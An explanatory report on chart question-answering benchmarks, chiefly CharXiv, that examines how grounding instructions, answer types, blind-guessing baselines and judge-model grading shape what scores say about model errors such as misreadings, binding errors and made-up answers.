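# Chart and figure benchmarks that require answers grounded in printed text, and what the requirement does to model errors

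## What it means to ground an answer in a figure's text

A multimodal model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. One common test of these models is chart question answering, in which the model receives a picture of a chart and must answer a question asked in ordinary language. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of charts and questions with reference answers. Some chart benchmarks require more than a correct answer. Their prompts may require the model to tie its answer to printed text, meaning the words and numbers visible in the figure, such as titles, axis labels, tick values and legend entries. They may also require the model to say when the figure contains no answer, or to point to its evidence. These requirements are all called grounding, and all are meant to reduce made-up answers. Finding out whether they do, or whether they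 mostly replace made-up answers with other mistakes, requires distinguishing the kinds of mistake first.

### How printed text reaches the model

*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) describes the usual design of these models, which has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector. A connector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes the mapped vectors and the question as one sequence and generates its answer piece by piece.

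A word printed under a bar reaches the language model as a few patches among many, with nothing to mark them as text. The model also retains patterns from training about what charts usually contain. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite earlier research that attributes invented content to over-reliance on this "language prior", with the image having less influence as the answer gets longer. *HalluScope* (2026) describes this as the common explanation in the field.

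### A chart with two bars

An invented bar chart illustrates the different mistakes. It has two bars, labelled North and South, and a y-axis with ticks printed at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The North bar reaches 48 and the South bar 31, but neither number is printed, so a reader has to estimate them from the ticks. The chart has no title, so its only printed text is the two bar labels and the six tick values.

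| Question | Answer given | In print? | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bar is taller? | North | Yes | Correct and grounded |
| Which bar is taller? | South | Yes | Binding error |
| What is the title? | Sales by Region | No | Unsupported |
| What is the title? | North | Yes | Binding error |
| What is the title? | There is none | No | Correct |
| How tall is the North bar? | 43 | No | Misreading |
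| How much taller is North than South? | 17 | No | Correct, by subtraction |

"Sales by Region" is an unsupported answer, also called a hallucinated answer, because nothing in the figure backs it. "South" is printed in the chart, and the model may have read it correctly, but it belongs to the other bar. This is a binding error, an answer that uses printed text belonging to a different line, bar, panel or role from the one in the question.

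The role of the printed text matters as much as its place, so "North" offered as a title also counts. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) show a real example from CharXiv, their benchmark of charts from scientific papers. One panel of the figure has no title. When asked for that panel's title, three of the six models whose replies they print, including GPT-4o, answered "Powell Q&A", a label printed in the figure for something else.

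### Misreading a figure and making something up

A misreading gets something in the figure wrong, as when a model puts the North bar at 43, whereas an unsupported answer has no basis in the figure. Definitions of hallucination often cover both. *ChartHal* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to information that is either absent from the visual input or inconsistent with it. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) also includes conflicts with established world knowledge. *Losing the Plot* (2025) lists "value fabrication" as a form of chart hallucination but defines it as producing incorrect numerical values, which would include misreading 48 as 43.

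For text, the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) draws a more useful distinction between intrinsic hallucination, where the output contradicts the source document, and extrinsic hallucination, where the output adds something that a reader cannot verify against the source. Misreadings of a figure resemble intrinsic hallucination, and unsupported answers resemble extrinsic hallucination. The survey also points out that extrinsic content can be true. Suppose the North and South chart came from a company report, the data really were sales by region, and the model guessed as much. The guess would be true but still unsupported, because support has to come from the image and nothing there backs the guess.

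In chart research, the closest match to this scheme is a set of error categories for captions. *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had people mark the errors in machine-written chart captions, and it illustrates the categories with a chart of voter turnout in US midterm elections. A caption that gives the wrong percentage for Asian voters in 1990 contains a value error, which is a misreading. One that gives Asian voters the highest turnout contains a label error, which is close to a binding error. One that ranks Vietnamese voters among Asians, when the chart has no such group, contains an out-of-context error, which is an unsupported answer. Of the 1,187 captions, 82% had at least one factual error. That rate is dated because the captions came from 2023 systems, but the categories are still useful.

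How often each kind of error occurs depends partly on how annotators sort the doubtful cases. *VisText* (2023) counted 86 "identity errors" in machine-written captions, where the caption attached a trend, often a correctly identified one, to the wrong variable, such as the wrong stretch of time. It counted only 12 value errors. But the annotators filed a case as an identity error whenever it could have been either, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks that binding was the bigger problem for the captioning models of the time. A model that puts the North bar at 31, for example, may have misjudged the bar's height, or it may have read the South bar correctly and attached the number to the wrong label.

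The same difficulty affects unsupported answers. If a model answers 43 for the North bar, it may have estimated the value poorly from the pixels or guessed without using them, and the answer alone does not show which. Some questions avoid this problem. If a chart has no title, any title a model gives is unsupported, however the model produced it. Grounding requirements appeal to benchmark builders in large part because they make differences in how a model reached its answer visible in the answer itself.

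Misreading a figure and inventing an answer also require different fixes. Better perception reduces misreading, but to avoid inventing answers a model must detect when the figure doesn't contain one, and improving one ability does not necessarily improve the other.

### Three requirements under one name

Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, observe that NLP researchers use "grounding" for any linking of text to data or to something non-textual, whereas in cognitive science it means the process by which two speakers establish what they need to share to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five notions that people tend to conflate. These include referential grounding, which ties a representation to the thing in the world it stands for, and epistemic grounding, which ties an expression to information stored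 in a knowledge base. Chart benchmarks are closest to epistemic grounding, with the figure in place of the knowledge base, and do not test whether a model's words refer to things in the world.

Even within that narrower sense, the benchmarks impose requirements that have little in common.

**The answer must be printed in the figure.** For the two-bar chart, this limits the model to the eight printed items. The rule is too strict because it excludes 17, the difference in height between the bars, which a reader can work out from the chart. It is also lax because it accepts any printed item, such as "South", whether or not it is the correct answer.

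**The model must say when the figure has no answer.** This rule can conflict with the requirement to answer with printed text. If a chart has no title, the correct reply to a question about its title is that there is none, but that reply is not printed in the chart. If the prompt insists on printed text and does not let the model report that the title is missing, the model can comply only by giving some other printed text, which would be a binding error. A model may also over-refuse, which means saying that there is no answer when the figure contains one.

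A model that reads charts well may still fail to notice when a chart lacks the information a question asks for. Wang and colleagues scored replies on ChartHal by whether they were free of hallucination. GPT-5 passed on 68% of ordinary questions but only 31% of questions about information missing from the chart. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, passed on 51% of the ordinary questions and 70% of those about missing information. A single accuracy score for both kinds of question would hide this difference.

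**The model must show its evidence.** This sense of grounding is the most familiar in computer vision, where Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit define visual grounding as locating the objects, regions or concepts in an image that a text refers to. Some tasks require both a written answer and the region that supports it. For the two-bar chart, a model might answer "North" and draw a box around the taller bar and its label. It might instead answer "North" and box the South bar, giving the right answer with the wrong evidence. If a question is about a title the chart lacks, the model has no region to box.

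A model can meet any one of these requirements and fail another, so a result about one of them says little about the rest.

### How grounding moved into the prompt

The early chart benchmarks did not need such rules because either the answer format or the model's design ruled out most invented answers.

Kahou, Michalski and colleagues (2017) generated more than a million questions about more than 100,000 synthetic plots for *FigureQA*. The questions came from 15 templates, and a typical one is whether the line called Medium Seafoam intersects the line called Light Gold. Every answer was yes or no, so a model could answer wrongly but could not invent a title. The designers balanced the two answers so that a model could not gain by favoring one, and they left the reading of text to existing tools in order to concentrate on reasoning.

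The next year, *DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018) introduced questions whose answers were words on the chart. Kafle and colleagues used templates to write about 3.5 million questions on 300,000 synthetic bar charts, and labelled the bars with common nouns picked at random. Most systems of the time chose each answer from a fixed list compiled in training, so they could not produce a label missing from that list. Kafle and colleagues built two models that could. One had a separate branch that predicted a box around the right label and then decoded the characters inside it. The other, SANDY, numbered every piece of text in the chart, up to 30, and could answer with either one of those numbers or an entry from a short list of common answers.

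On the two-bar chart, the version of SANDY that assumed perfect text recognition would have had eight numbered items to choose from. It could not have answered "Sales by Region", because no output stood for those words. The architecture enforced the rule about printed text by preventing invented labels, but it still allowed binding errors, such as picking "South" for the taller bar.

Other datasets of the period made the source of each answer explicit. *A survey on VQA_Datasets and Approaches* (2021) reports that LEAF-QA sorted its answers into words in the chart, common words such as yes and no, and names of chart types.

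Many sensible questions about a plot have answers that are neither printed in it nor in a fixed vocabulary. Methani, Ganguly and colleagues (2019) made this their central criticism in *PlotQA*. They collected 7,000 questions from crowdworkers, reduced them to 74 templates, and generated 28.9 million questions about 224,377 plots of real data from the World Bank and other sources. About 81% of the answers were of this kind, as is 39.5, the average height of the North and South bars. Three existing models scored below 8%. The paper's own system, which extracted a data table from the plot and then queried it, reached 22.5%.

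*ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) dropped the templates. Its charts came from four websites (Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD). Crowdworkers wrote 9,608 of the questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from written summaries of the charts. The answers were open, which hurt the older approach of picking an answer from a list. PReFIL, a model that works this way, had scored 96% on one of the DVQA test sets when given perfect text recognition, but it scored 4.8% on ChartQA.

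ChartQA's grading accepted any number within 5% of the reference answer, to allow for small errors in extracting data. For the North bar, that means anything from 45.6 to 50.4, so a model that merely copied the top tick, 50, would be marked correct. The question generator also produced some questions that the chart could not answer, such as which province includes Cape Town, and Masry and colleagues filtered them out as defects. That was reasonable for a test of chart reading, but it meant that the benchmark could not catch a model that answers such questions anyway.

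Multimodal models then removed the old limits on output. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (Yi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from fixed answer lists, through models that assembled a vocabulary from the text of each chart, to models that write freely from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 word pieces. This change solved the missing-word problem, as the paper says, but the old limits had also prevented some errors. SANDY could answer only with text from the chart or a short list of common answers, so it could not make up a title. A model that writes freely can make up the title "Sales by Region" as easily as it can copy the printed label "North", and nothing in its design favours the printed text.

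Anyone who wants an answer from a figure's printed text now has to ask for it with a line in the prompt, called a grounding instruction. The one Wang and colleagues wrote for CharXiv in 2024 is unusually direct. It requires the final answer to be "grounded to some text that is explicitly written" in the chart and relevant to the question.

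## How CharXiv words its grounding instructions

CharXiv's prompts use several instructions, one of which refers to text "explicitly written" in the chart. The instruction for each reasoning question depends on the question's answer.

### From arXiv papers to questions

Wang and colleagues took their figures from papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and September 2023, in eight subjects that include physics, computer science and economics. Most figures in such papers are diagrams, illustrations or photographs, so they first used an image model to pick out figures that resembled the charts in older benchmarks. Graduate students then reviewed these candidates in groups of ten and kept one chart from each group, which had to look different from those already chosen. Wang and colleagues then removed near-duplicates and any chart that was blurry or poorly labelled. This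 last filter matters for a test of printed text because a model should not lose points over a label that nobody could read.

CharXiv contains 2,323 charts. The answers are public for the 1,000 charts in the validation set, which most developers use, and private for the other 1,323.

Each chart has four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions come from 19 templates about basic elements, such as the title, the leftmost tick on the x-axis or the number of lines. For each chart, annotators went down a shuffled list of templates and took the first three that could be answered from the chart and the first that could not. Many figures contain several panels, called subplots, and questions about these figures specify a subplot by its row and column. *ChartMuseum* (2025), a later chart benchmark, sampled 50 CharXiv charts for comparison and found that 54% had subplots.

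The reasoning questions took more manual work. An annotator was shown the chart with ten sample questions and answers from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. The annotator could adopt a sample question, change one or write a new one. The question had to have one definite answer that a reader could get from the chart alone, without its caption or expert knowledge. The annotator then wrote the answer and labelled it as one of four types. The type determined the instruction later given to models with the question.

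The CharXiv annotator knew the answer before the question had an instruction, but someone who brings a chart and a question to a model usually doesn't know whether the answer is printed in the chart. CharXiv's grounding instruction reveals whether it is, so the instruction is a hint as well as a restriction. With that hint, the model can look for the answer and does not have to finish with a calculation.

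### The four answer types

Applying the published percentages to the 1,000 reasoning questions in the validation set gives the number of questions of each type. The examples in this table use the two-bar chart from the previous section, which has a North bar at 48, a South bar at 31 and ticks printed from 0 to 50.

| Answer type | Questions | Core of the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-in-chart | 440 | "must be grounded to some text that is explicitly written" | Which bar is taller? North |
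| Text-in-general | 99 | Choose one of the options in the question, or reply with a short phrase | Is North taller than South, yes or no? Yes |
| Number-in-chart | 232 | "grounded to a number" written in the chart, "even if it's an approximate value" | Which printed tick is nearest the top of the North bar? 50 |
| Number-in-general | 229 | Give an exact integer, or a set number of decimal places | How much taller is North than South? 17 |

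About two-thirds of the questions therefore carry a grounding instruction, and the private test set has almost the same share.

The text-in-chart instruction also requires the text to be "relevant to the question". Only this phrase addresses binding errors, and it does little to prevent them. If the question asks which of two bars is taller and a model wrongly answers "South", the answer still meets the instruction, because "South" is printed in the chart and is relevant as the name of one of the bars.

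Two further formatting lines require models to separate multiple terms with commas and to give the full names of subplots and labels unless the question asks for something shorter. A sample question published by Stanford AIMS Lab, which has collected replies from 37 mostly older models, shows why the rule about full names is needed. The question asks which subplot in the bottom row contains the bar with the highest density. A reader might naturally reply with a panel letter, but the reference answer is the subplot's whole title, "Histogram of error by IHR (t_3)". Only 8% of the models answered correctly, but the naming rule was not the main obstacle, since the wrong replies the lab shows also garble the title or name a different panel.

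For numbers, the clause about approximate values means that the same question about the same bar can have either of two answers, and the model has to work out from the instruction which one the annotator had in mind. If an annotator asks roughly how tall the North bar is and records the answer as 50, the nearest printed tick, the question is number-in-chart. A model that reads the bar carefully and answers 48 is then wrong, because the grading requires the exact value of the reference answer. If the annotator had recorded 48 and chosen number-in-general, the instruction would have asked for an exact integer, and 50 would have been wrong.

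The grounding instructions seem intended to make grading easier as well as to prevent invented answers. Wang and colleagues say that they imposed short answers to make automatic grading easy, and a printed answer is the easiest kind to check. Two careful readers may estimate the North bar at 47 and 48, but they will copy the same tick label. The number-in-chart instruction also lets the model extract a number from longer text, which helps produce one clean value.

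None of the four instructions lets the model reply that the chart has no answer. This does no harm here because the annotators made sure that every reasoning question had one. Only descriptive questions allow such a reply, and most of their templates tell the model when to reply "Not Applicable".

### What "explicitly written" settles

Seven of CharXiv's 19 descriptive templates ask for something "explicitly written": the title, the two axis labels, and the outermost tick at each end of the two axes. To answer, the model only has to copy a few characters from the figure. Scientific figures often leave it unclear which characters to copy, and most of the wording in these instructions deals with such cases.

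When subplots are stacked in a column, authors often print the x-axis label only under the lowest one, so the upper subplots could be read as having no label. Under CharXiv's instruction, a shared label counts as the label of every subplot that uses the axis. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the correct x-axis label for a subplot is "BJD-2450000", a date scale used in astronomy. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet replied that the label was not applicable. Reka Core and InternVL Chat V1.5 gave the name of a spectral line, hydrogen-alpha. The other two models found the right label but dropped a zero. Of these six wrong replies, only the first two can be attributed to the rule about shared axes.

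Some plots have one y-axis on the left and another on the right, each with its own label. The instruction tells the model to use the left one, or the bottom one if there are two x-axes. In the example for this rule, the correct label is "LLC (Ways)", but GPT-4o and Reka Core both answered "MBW (%)". Wang and colleagues say several models made this error because they ignored the instruction and took the label on the right. That label is also a y-axis label printed in the subplot, so the answer is wrong only because of a convention that nobody could have guessed without the instruction.

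CharXiv's templates for the y-axis ask for the "spatially lowest" and "spatially highest" labelled tick. Specifying position lets the questions work for axes whose values increase downwards and for axes labelled with words. In one chart, the lowest tick on the y-axis is "CC daily 4.00PM". GPT-4o answered 0.2 and Claude 3 Sonnet answered -1.00, as if the axis had to be numerical.

**Units and scales.** Plotting software often prints a multiplier such as "×10³" once in the corner of a plot and then labels the ticks 1, 2, 3. CharXiv instructs the model to ignore anything written apart from the tick, so the right answer for the tick labeled 3 is 3, not 3,000. A model that correctly converts the value would be marked wrong.

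CharXiv treats a subplot marked only "(a)" as untitled, even though the letter is printed where a title would be.

These rules make the questions fair to grade. They also mean that a model can score low on a copying task either because it read the figure badly or because it read the figure well but missed a clause in a long prompt, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

The clauses can also disappear when other people run the benchmark. EvalScope, a tool for running many benchmarks, includes a sample CharXiv question about the highest tick on a y-axis. Its instruction keeps "explicitly written" and the line about separate units, but omits the clauses about shared axes and about choosing between left and right. The longest descriptive prompt in EvalScope's version is 432 characters, shorter than the original instruction for tick spacing alone. Under the shorter wording, a model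 cannot know which y-axis to use when a plot has two. Two CharXiv scores may therefore come from prompts that differ in the details the original wording was meant to settle.

### How much a model can guess without the chart

If an answer has to match text in a figure, guessing should rarely work for a model that cannot see the figure. Wang and colleagues measured this with a blind baseline. They gave GPT-4o the questions without the charts and told it to "randomly guess a reasonable answer based on the question only". It got 108 of the 1,000 reasoning questions right, and its success varied greatly by type:

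- 4.32% on text-in-chart, or 19 of 440 questions
- 39.39% on text-in-general, or 39 of 99
- 5.60% on number-in-chart, or 13 of 232
- 16.16% on number-in-general, or 37 of 229

The text-in-general rate is high because the question itself often limits the answer. It may list options, or it may ask about something like the trend of a curve, which has only a few sensible answers. One example in CharXiv's grading prompt asks which of four intervals contains a curve's maximum, so a model answering without the image has a one in four chance of guessing correctly. *DatBench* (2026), a project to clean up benchmarks for multimodal models, shows how much options can help. When it turned the multiple-choice questions of AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, into open ones, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.

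Number-in-general questions are somewhat guessable too, probably because many of them ask for a count, and counts in charts are usually small integers.

A blind model is much less likely to guess the answer to a text-in-chart question. Another sample from Stanford AIMS Lab asks which model shows a greater decline in accuracy between two sessions, and the answer is "Joint-CNN". A guesser could list many plausible names of neural networks without including that one. The 19 lucky answers may well include subplot letters, since some questions ask for the letter of a panel and "a" or "b" is a likely answer.

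CharXiv's reasoning questions are harder to guess than ChartQA's, but they are not unusual among chart benchmarks. *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, answering without seeing the charts, scored 30.04% on ChartQA and 10.80% on CharXiv's reasoning questions. GPT-4o scored similarly on ReachQA (10.75%) and ChartX (11.46%), two benchmarks of synthetic charts.

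The low blind rates come from the kind of answer required and aren't evidence that the instruction's wording had any effect. The appendix with the blind prompt doesn't state whether GPT-4o received the type instructions with the questions.

Once the model can see the chart, the requirement makes guessing easier, because a model that can read the labels and is told the answer is printed only has to choose among them. A random guess at the taller of two bars is right half the time, and a random pick from a legend with five entries is right one time in five, far above the 4.32% scored without seeing the chart. Questions of this kind are common in CharXiv. *ChartMuseum* found that 25 of 50 sampled questions were about extreme values, such as the highest or lowest, though it adds that they take several steps of reasoning to answer. The grounding instruction therefore makes an invented answer almost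 certain to be wrong, but a model that reads labels well and curves badly can still score by picking a label.

### Correcting the 2024 scores for guessing

When shown the charts, GPT-4o scored highest on text-in-general questions, whose answers need not be printed in the chart. This does not show that models do better without the grounding requirement, because the raw scores of the four question types are not comparable. A baseline that guessed without seeing the charts answered 39% of the text-in-general questions correctly.

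A standard correction assumes that a model truly works out some share *k* of the answers and guesses on the rest, with the same success rate as the blind baseline. Its score is then *k* plus the lucky part of the remainder:

score = *k* + (100 − *k*) × blind / 100

Solving for *k* gives the corrected score, as a percentage:

*k* = 100 × (score − blind) / (100 − blind)

For GPT-4o on text-in-general questions, that is 100 × (61.62 − 39.39) / (100 − 39.39), or about 37. The next table applies the formula to GPT-4o and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best reasoning score on CharXiv's project page (Princeton NLP, 2024). The human scores come from people who saw the same questions and instructions as the models.

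| Answer type | Blind GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, corrected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-in-chart | 4.32 | 50.00 | 48 | 61.14 | 59 | 77.27 |
| Text-in-general | 39.39 | 61.62 | 37 | 78.79 | 65 | 77.78 |
| Number-in-chart | 5.60 | 47.84 | 45 | 63.79 | 62 | 84.91 |
| Number-in-general | 16.16 | 34.50 | 22 | 46.72 | 36 | 83.41 |

For GPT-4o, the correction moves text-in-general from first place to third, behind both types with printed answers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text-in-general stays first, but its lead over text-in-chart shrinks from about 18 points to 6. The correction thus removes most or all of the apparent advantage of unprinted text, but it does not establish an advantage for printed text.

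GPT-4o's corrected score on text-in-general questions is also uncertain because there are only 99 of them, and a different selection of questions could move the score by about 15 points either way. On the test set, which has 130 such questions, GPT-4o's raw scores were nearly equal, at 52.31% on text-in-general and 52.15% on text-in-chart, so its raw lead disappeared even without the correction.

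GPT-4o's corrected score is 45 on questions where the number is printed and 22 on questions where it isn't, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a similar gap. Each type has more than 200 questions, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a model guesses blindly on every question it fails to work out. This is often false, because a model that misreads the North bar as 43 has not guessed and has no chance of being right by luck. The assumption can be far off for weaker models. Wang and colleagues tested 13 open models that could see the charts, and compared with GPT-4o answering without them, ten scored lower on text-in-general questions and nine on number-in-general, which would make their corrected scores negative. Some of that gap is due to GPT-4o being the better guesser, but misreading a chart can also lead a model away from the answer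 that common sense would suggest.

The formula probably errs in the other direction on text-in-chart questions, because it assumes a guessing rate of 4.32%, and a model that can see the labels may do much better by picking one. If such picks succeeded 21% of the time, about the rate for random picks from a five-entry legend, GPT-4o's corrected text-in-chart score would fall to 37, level with its text-in-general score. The change in the order of GPT-4o's scores therefore depends on an untested assumption.

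The formula also assumes that the questions a model can't work out are as guessable as the ones it can, and it uses one 2024 model's guesses for every other model. Newer scores from runs without images would help, but they are scarce. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) filtered most of the 43 benchmarks it studied to remove questions that models could answer without images. It could not do this for CharXiv because it had too few valid scores from such runs.

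### Different questions, not just different instructions

CharXiv has no comparison that isolates the effect of its grounding instructions, because no question appears both with and without its instruction. The score gaps between question types don't measure that effect, even with a perfect correction for guessing, because the types also contain different questions. A number-in-chart question can end with reading off a tick, while a number-in-general question may require counting, subtracting or estimating.

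A model's accuracy on the descriptive questions can vary widely with the task alone. Claude 3 Sonnet named the leftmost tick on the x-axis correctly 88% of the time, but correctly counted the labelled ticks across all axes only 8% of the time. The total, unlike the ticks themselves, is not printed on the chart. Twenty of the 24 models scored below 10% on the counting template, while people scored 93%. GPT-4o scored highest among the models at 60%, compared with its 88% for reading the leftmost tick.

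People also scored almost as well on reasoning questions whose answers were unprinted numbers (83.41%) as on those whose answers were printed ones (84.91%). GPT-4o scored 13 points lower on the unprinted numbers than on the printed ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17 points lower. The 2024 models seem to have lacked the ability to count and calculate from a figure, and telling them where the answer is written would not have given them that ability.

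Human scores are lower on the text questions, at about 77% for both types, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly above people on text-in-general questions, at 78.79%. Wang and colleagues suspect that people did not score higher because of grading errors or participants' mistakes. If grading errors are part of the reason, models may also have been unable to reach 100% on these questions.

### Scores by type after 2024

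These figures predate newer models, which score far higher on CharXiv overall. The evaluation company Mercor reports 94.6% for GPT-5.5 on the original benchmark, and a 20-point gap between answer types could easily have closed since the earlier results. A search found no scores by answer type for models from 2025 or 2026.

Recent papers divide the results in other ways. *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* used CharXiv's official prompts, including the type instructions, but its main results give one score for reasoning and one for description. *Think with Structured Grounding* (2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read charts, reports a single reasoning score of 67.8%, 20 points above GPT-4o's in 2024. *Hierarchical Visual Agent* (2026) used a language model to sort the 1,000 validation questions into six groups by the reasoning they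 require, including reading a value, finding an extreme and counting occurrences.

That division helps show what a model can do with a chart, but it mixes printed and unprinted answers. A question about an extreme may ask for the name of the highest line, which is printed in the legend, or for the line's peak value, which may not be printed anywhere. Splitting results by answer type should still be easy, since CharXiv's public files include the answer type of every validation question and anyone who runs the benchmark needs this information to build the prompts.

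## How answers are graded and what a score shows

CharXiv gives its grounding instructions to the model that answers but not to the grader. The grader is a judge model, a language model that scores an answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o. They decided against exact matching because many charts contain Greek letters and mathematical notation, which people type in different ways. Exact matching would reject "alpha" when the reference was "α".

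### From reply to score

The number-in-chart question asks roughly how tall the North bar is, and the reference answer is the nearest printed tick, 50. Suppose a model replies that the bar ends just below the top tick, at about 48. GPT-4o grades the reply 0 or 1, given the question, the reference answer, scoring rules and two worked examples. It extracts the final answer, 48, compares it with 50, and gives a 0 because the rules for numbers require exactly equal values.

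Wang and colleagues give the judge the original question without the answer-type instruction, and they don't give it the chart. The judge therefore can't tell whether an answer is printed in the figure, and its rules don't require it to check. CharXiv tests grounding only indirectly. A reply that matches the reference answer to a text-in-chart question is printed in the chart, but the model may not have read it there. When GPT-4o guessed without seeing the charts, its 19 correct text-in-chart answers each received the same credit as an answer read from a chart.

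For text answers, the rules allow some differences in notation but require the content to match. The judge should accept "b" for "(b)" and several terms in any order, but reject "ACC" for "ACC+".

A score of 0 is even less informative than a score of 1, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. In one worked example in the judge's prompt, the question is which curve crosses a line exactly three times. The reference answer is P56962, the reply is P55762, and the score is 0. If P55762 is the label of another curve, the model made a binding error. If the chart has no such label, the model either misread the right one or made up a name. An empty reply also scores 0, so guessing can't lower a model's score.

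Other grading schemes treat invented details separately. Anthropic (2026) describes one in the system card, or model test report, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It is GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts about professional documents from the company Surge AI, with expert-written rubrics that penalize hallucinated details. This approach requires an expert to write a rubric for every prompt, whereas CharXiv's judge needs only a short reference answer.

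### Exact equality and tolerance

The next table compares grading by exact equality with grading by ChartQA's 5% tolerance for the North bar, whose true height is 48. The reference answer could be either the nearest tick, 50, or the true height.

| Model's answer | Reference 50, exact | Reference 50, within 5% | Reference 48, exact | Reference 48, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
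| 48 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 47 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 43 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

When the reference is 50, exact equality marks an answer of 48 wrong even though the model didn't fail to read the chart. That grade is defensible, because the model was told to answer with a number written in the chart and 48 is not written there. But the lost point then measures whether the model followed the instruction rather than how well it read the bar.

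A worked example in CharXiv's judge prompt may have the same problem. For a question about the value of a red curve at t=10, the reference answer is 0.01, and a reply of 0.012 scores 0. If 0.01 was only the nearest printed tick, 0.012 could have been the better reading.

A percentage tolerance also causes problems because the permitted error grows with the size of the answer. For the North bar, 5% is 2.4 units, about a quarter of the gap between ticks. For a bar of height 2 on the same axis, it would be 0.1, a smaller difference than most people could read off the chart. If the answer is the year 2020, the permitted error is 101 years, so 1950 passes. The tolerance makes no difference for counts below 20, because 5% of the count is less than one.

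Chartography, another Surge AI benchmark, has 100 tasks on specialized charts such as wind roses and candlestick charts, and experts set an acceptable range for each answer, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. An expert might accept anything from 47 to 49 for the North bar, so the careful reading would pass and the copied tick would fail. This seems the best of the three rules for estimated values, but it would defeat the purpose of a question meant to have a printed answer.

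### Current scores

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 47.1% on CharXiv's reasoning questions, the best result of any model in the original paper, while people scored 80.5%. Several models now score well above that human result.

| Model or group | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 47.1% | – |
| People (2024) | 80.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 85.1% |
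| Kimi K3 | 84.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. Those for the two Mythos models come from the June card for Mythos 5. The Chinese lab Moonshot reports the Kimi K3 scores in its model card, *Kimi K3*. All are overall scores, which combine the four answer types.

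The human score is an imperfect baseline because, as Wang and colleagues suspected, grading errors and participants' mistakes may have lowered it. The new results suggest that the mistakes had the larger effect. If Mythos 5 can match the reference on 93.5% of the questions, then at most about 6.5% can have references that are impossible to match, whereas people missed 19.5%. This argument assumes that the 2024 judge was about as strict as the current one and that the model had not memorized faulty references. A score of 88.9% means that the model agreed with the annotators more often than a group of participants did in 2024, but it doesn't establish that the model reads every kind of chart better than people.

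In the runs with tools, the Claude models could crop the image and write Python code to analyze it. This reduced Mythos 5's failures from about 111 in every 1,000 questions to 65. The tools supply no new information about the chart, so the improvement must come from seeing it more clearly, measuring it or calculating more reliably. With the tools, the model could therefore answer at least 46 of the 111 questions it had failed.

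Tools make a much larger difference on Chartography, where Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 42.6% without them and 86.2% with them. That September card has no CharXiv section, probably because scores there leave little room for improvement. A model could therefore score near 90% on CharXiv and still read fewer than half of a set of specialized charts correctly from the image alone, although the Chartography score comes from a later model and a different grading rule.

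Anthropic graded Mythos 5 with the original grading prompts from Wang and colleagues, but used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge instead of their GPT-4o. Anthropic found that its previous judge, the older Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes failed to return its verdict in the required format, particularly when the model under test had produced a long record of tool use. According to Anthropic, these failures artificially lowered scores on CharXiv and on LAB-Bench FigQA, a test with figures from biology papers, so a correct answer could lose its point because of the judge's formatting error.

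At the same time, Anthropic stopped removing the model's thinking trace, the working it writes before its answer, from the text sent to the judge. This had a negligible effect on most models' scores, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored noticeably lower on CharXiv. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the judge may sometimes extract a candidate answer that the model wrote in its trace and then rejected. In the table, Opus 4.6 is almost 12 points behind Sonnet 4.6 without tools, and some of that gap may come from the grading.

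Anthropic reran its earlier models after these changes to keep its own comparisons fair. It reran Mythos Preview again for the June card, and the scores moved from 86.1% to 86.2% without tools and from 93.2% to 92.5% with them. Repeated runs under similar conditions therefore agree closely, but Mythos 5's 1-point lead over Mythos Preview with tools is still too small to mean much.

Comparisons across developers are less reliable because developers choose their own judges and often copy competitors' scores from published reports. For DRACO, a benchmark of long research reports, Anthropic cites a finding that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of the systems. The effect should be smaller on CharXiv, where the judge only compares two short answers, but Anthropic does not report how much its change of judge moved the CharXiv scores.

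### Testing for memorized answers

A model might also match a reference answer because it saw that answer in training, which is called contamination. CharXiv is especially exposed because its figures and validation answers are public.

Anthropic checked the training data of Mythos Preview for contamination by taking questions with distinctive answers and searching for exact matches, and it searched separately for the images. Anthropic had filtered out copies of the evaluation images, but most of the question-and-answer pairs were in the data as text, so the model could have learned an answer without seeing the chart.

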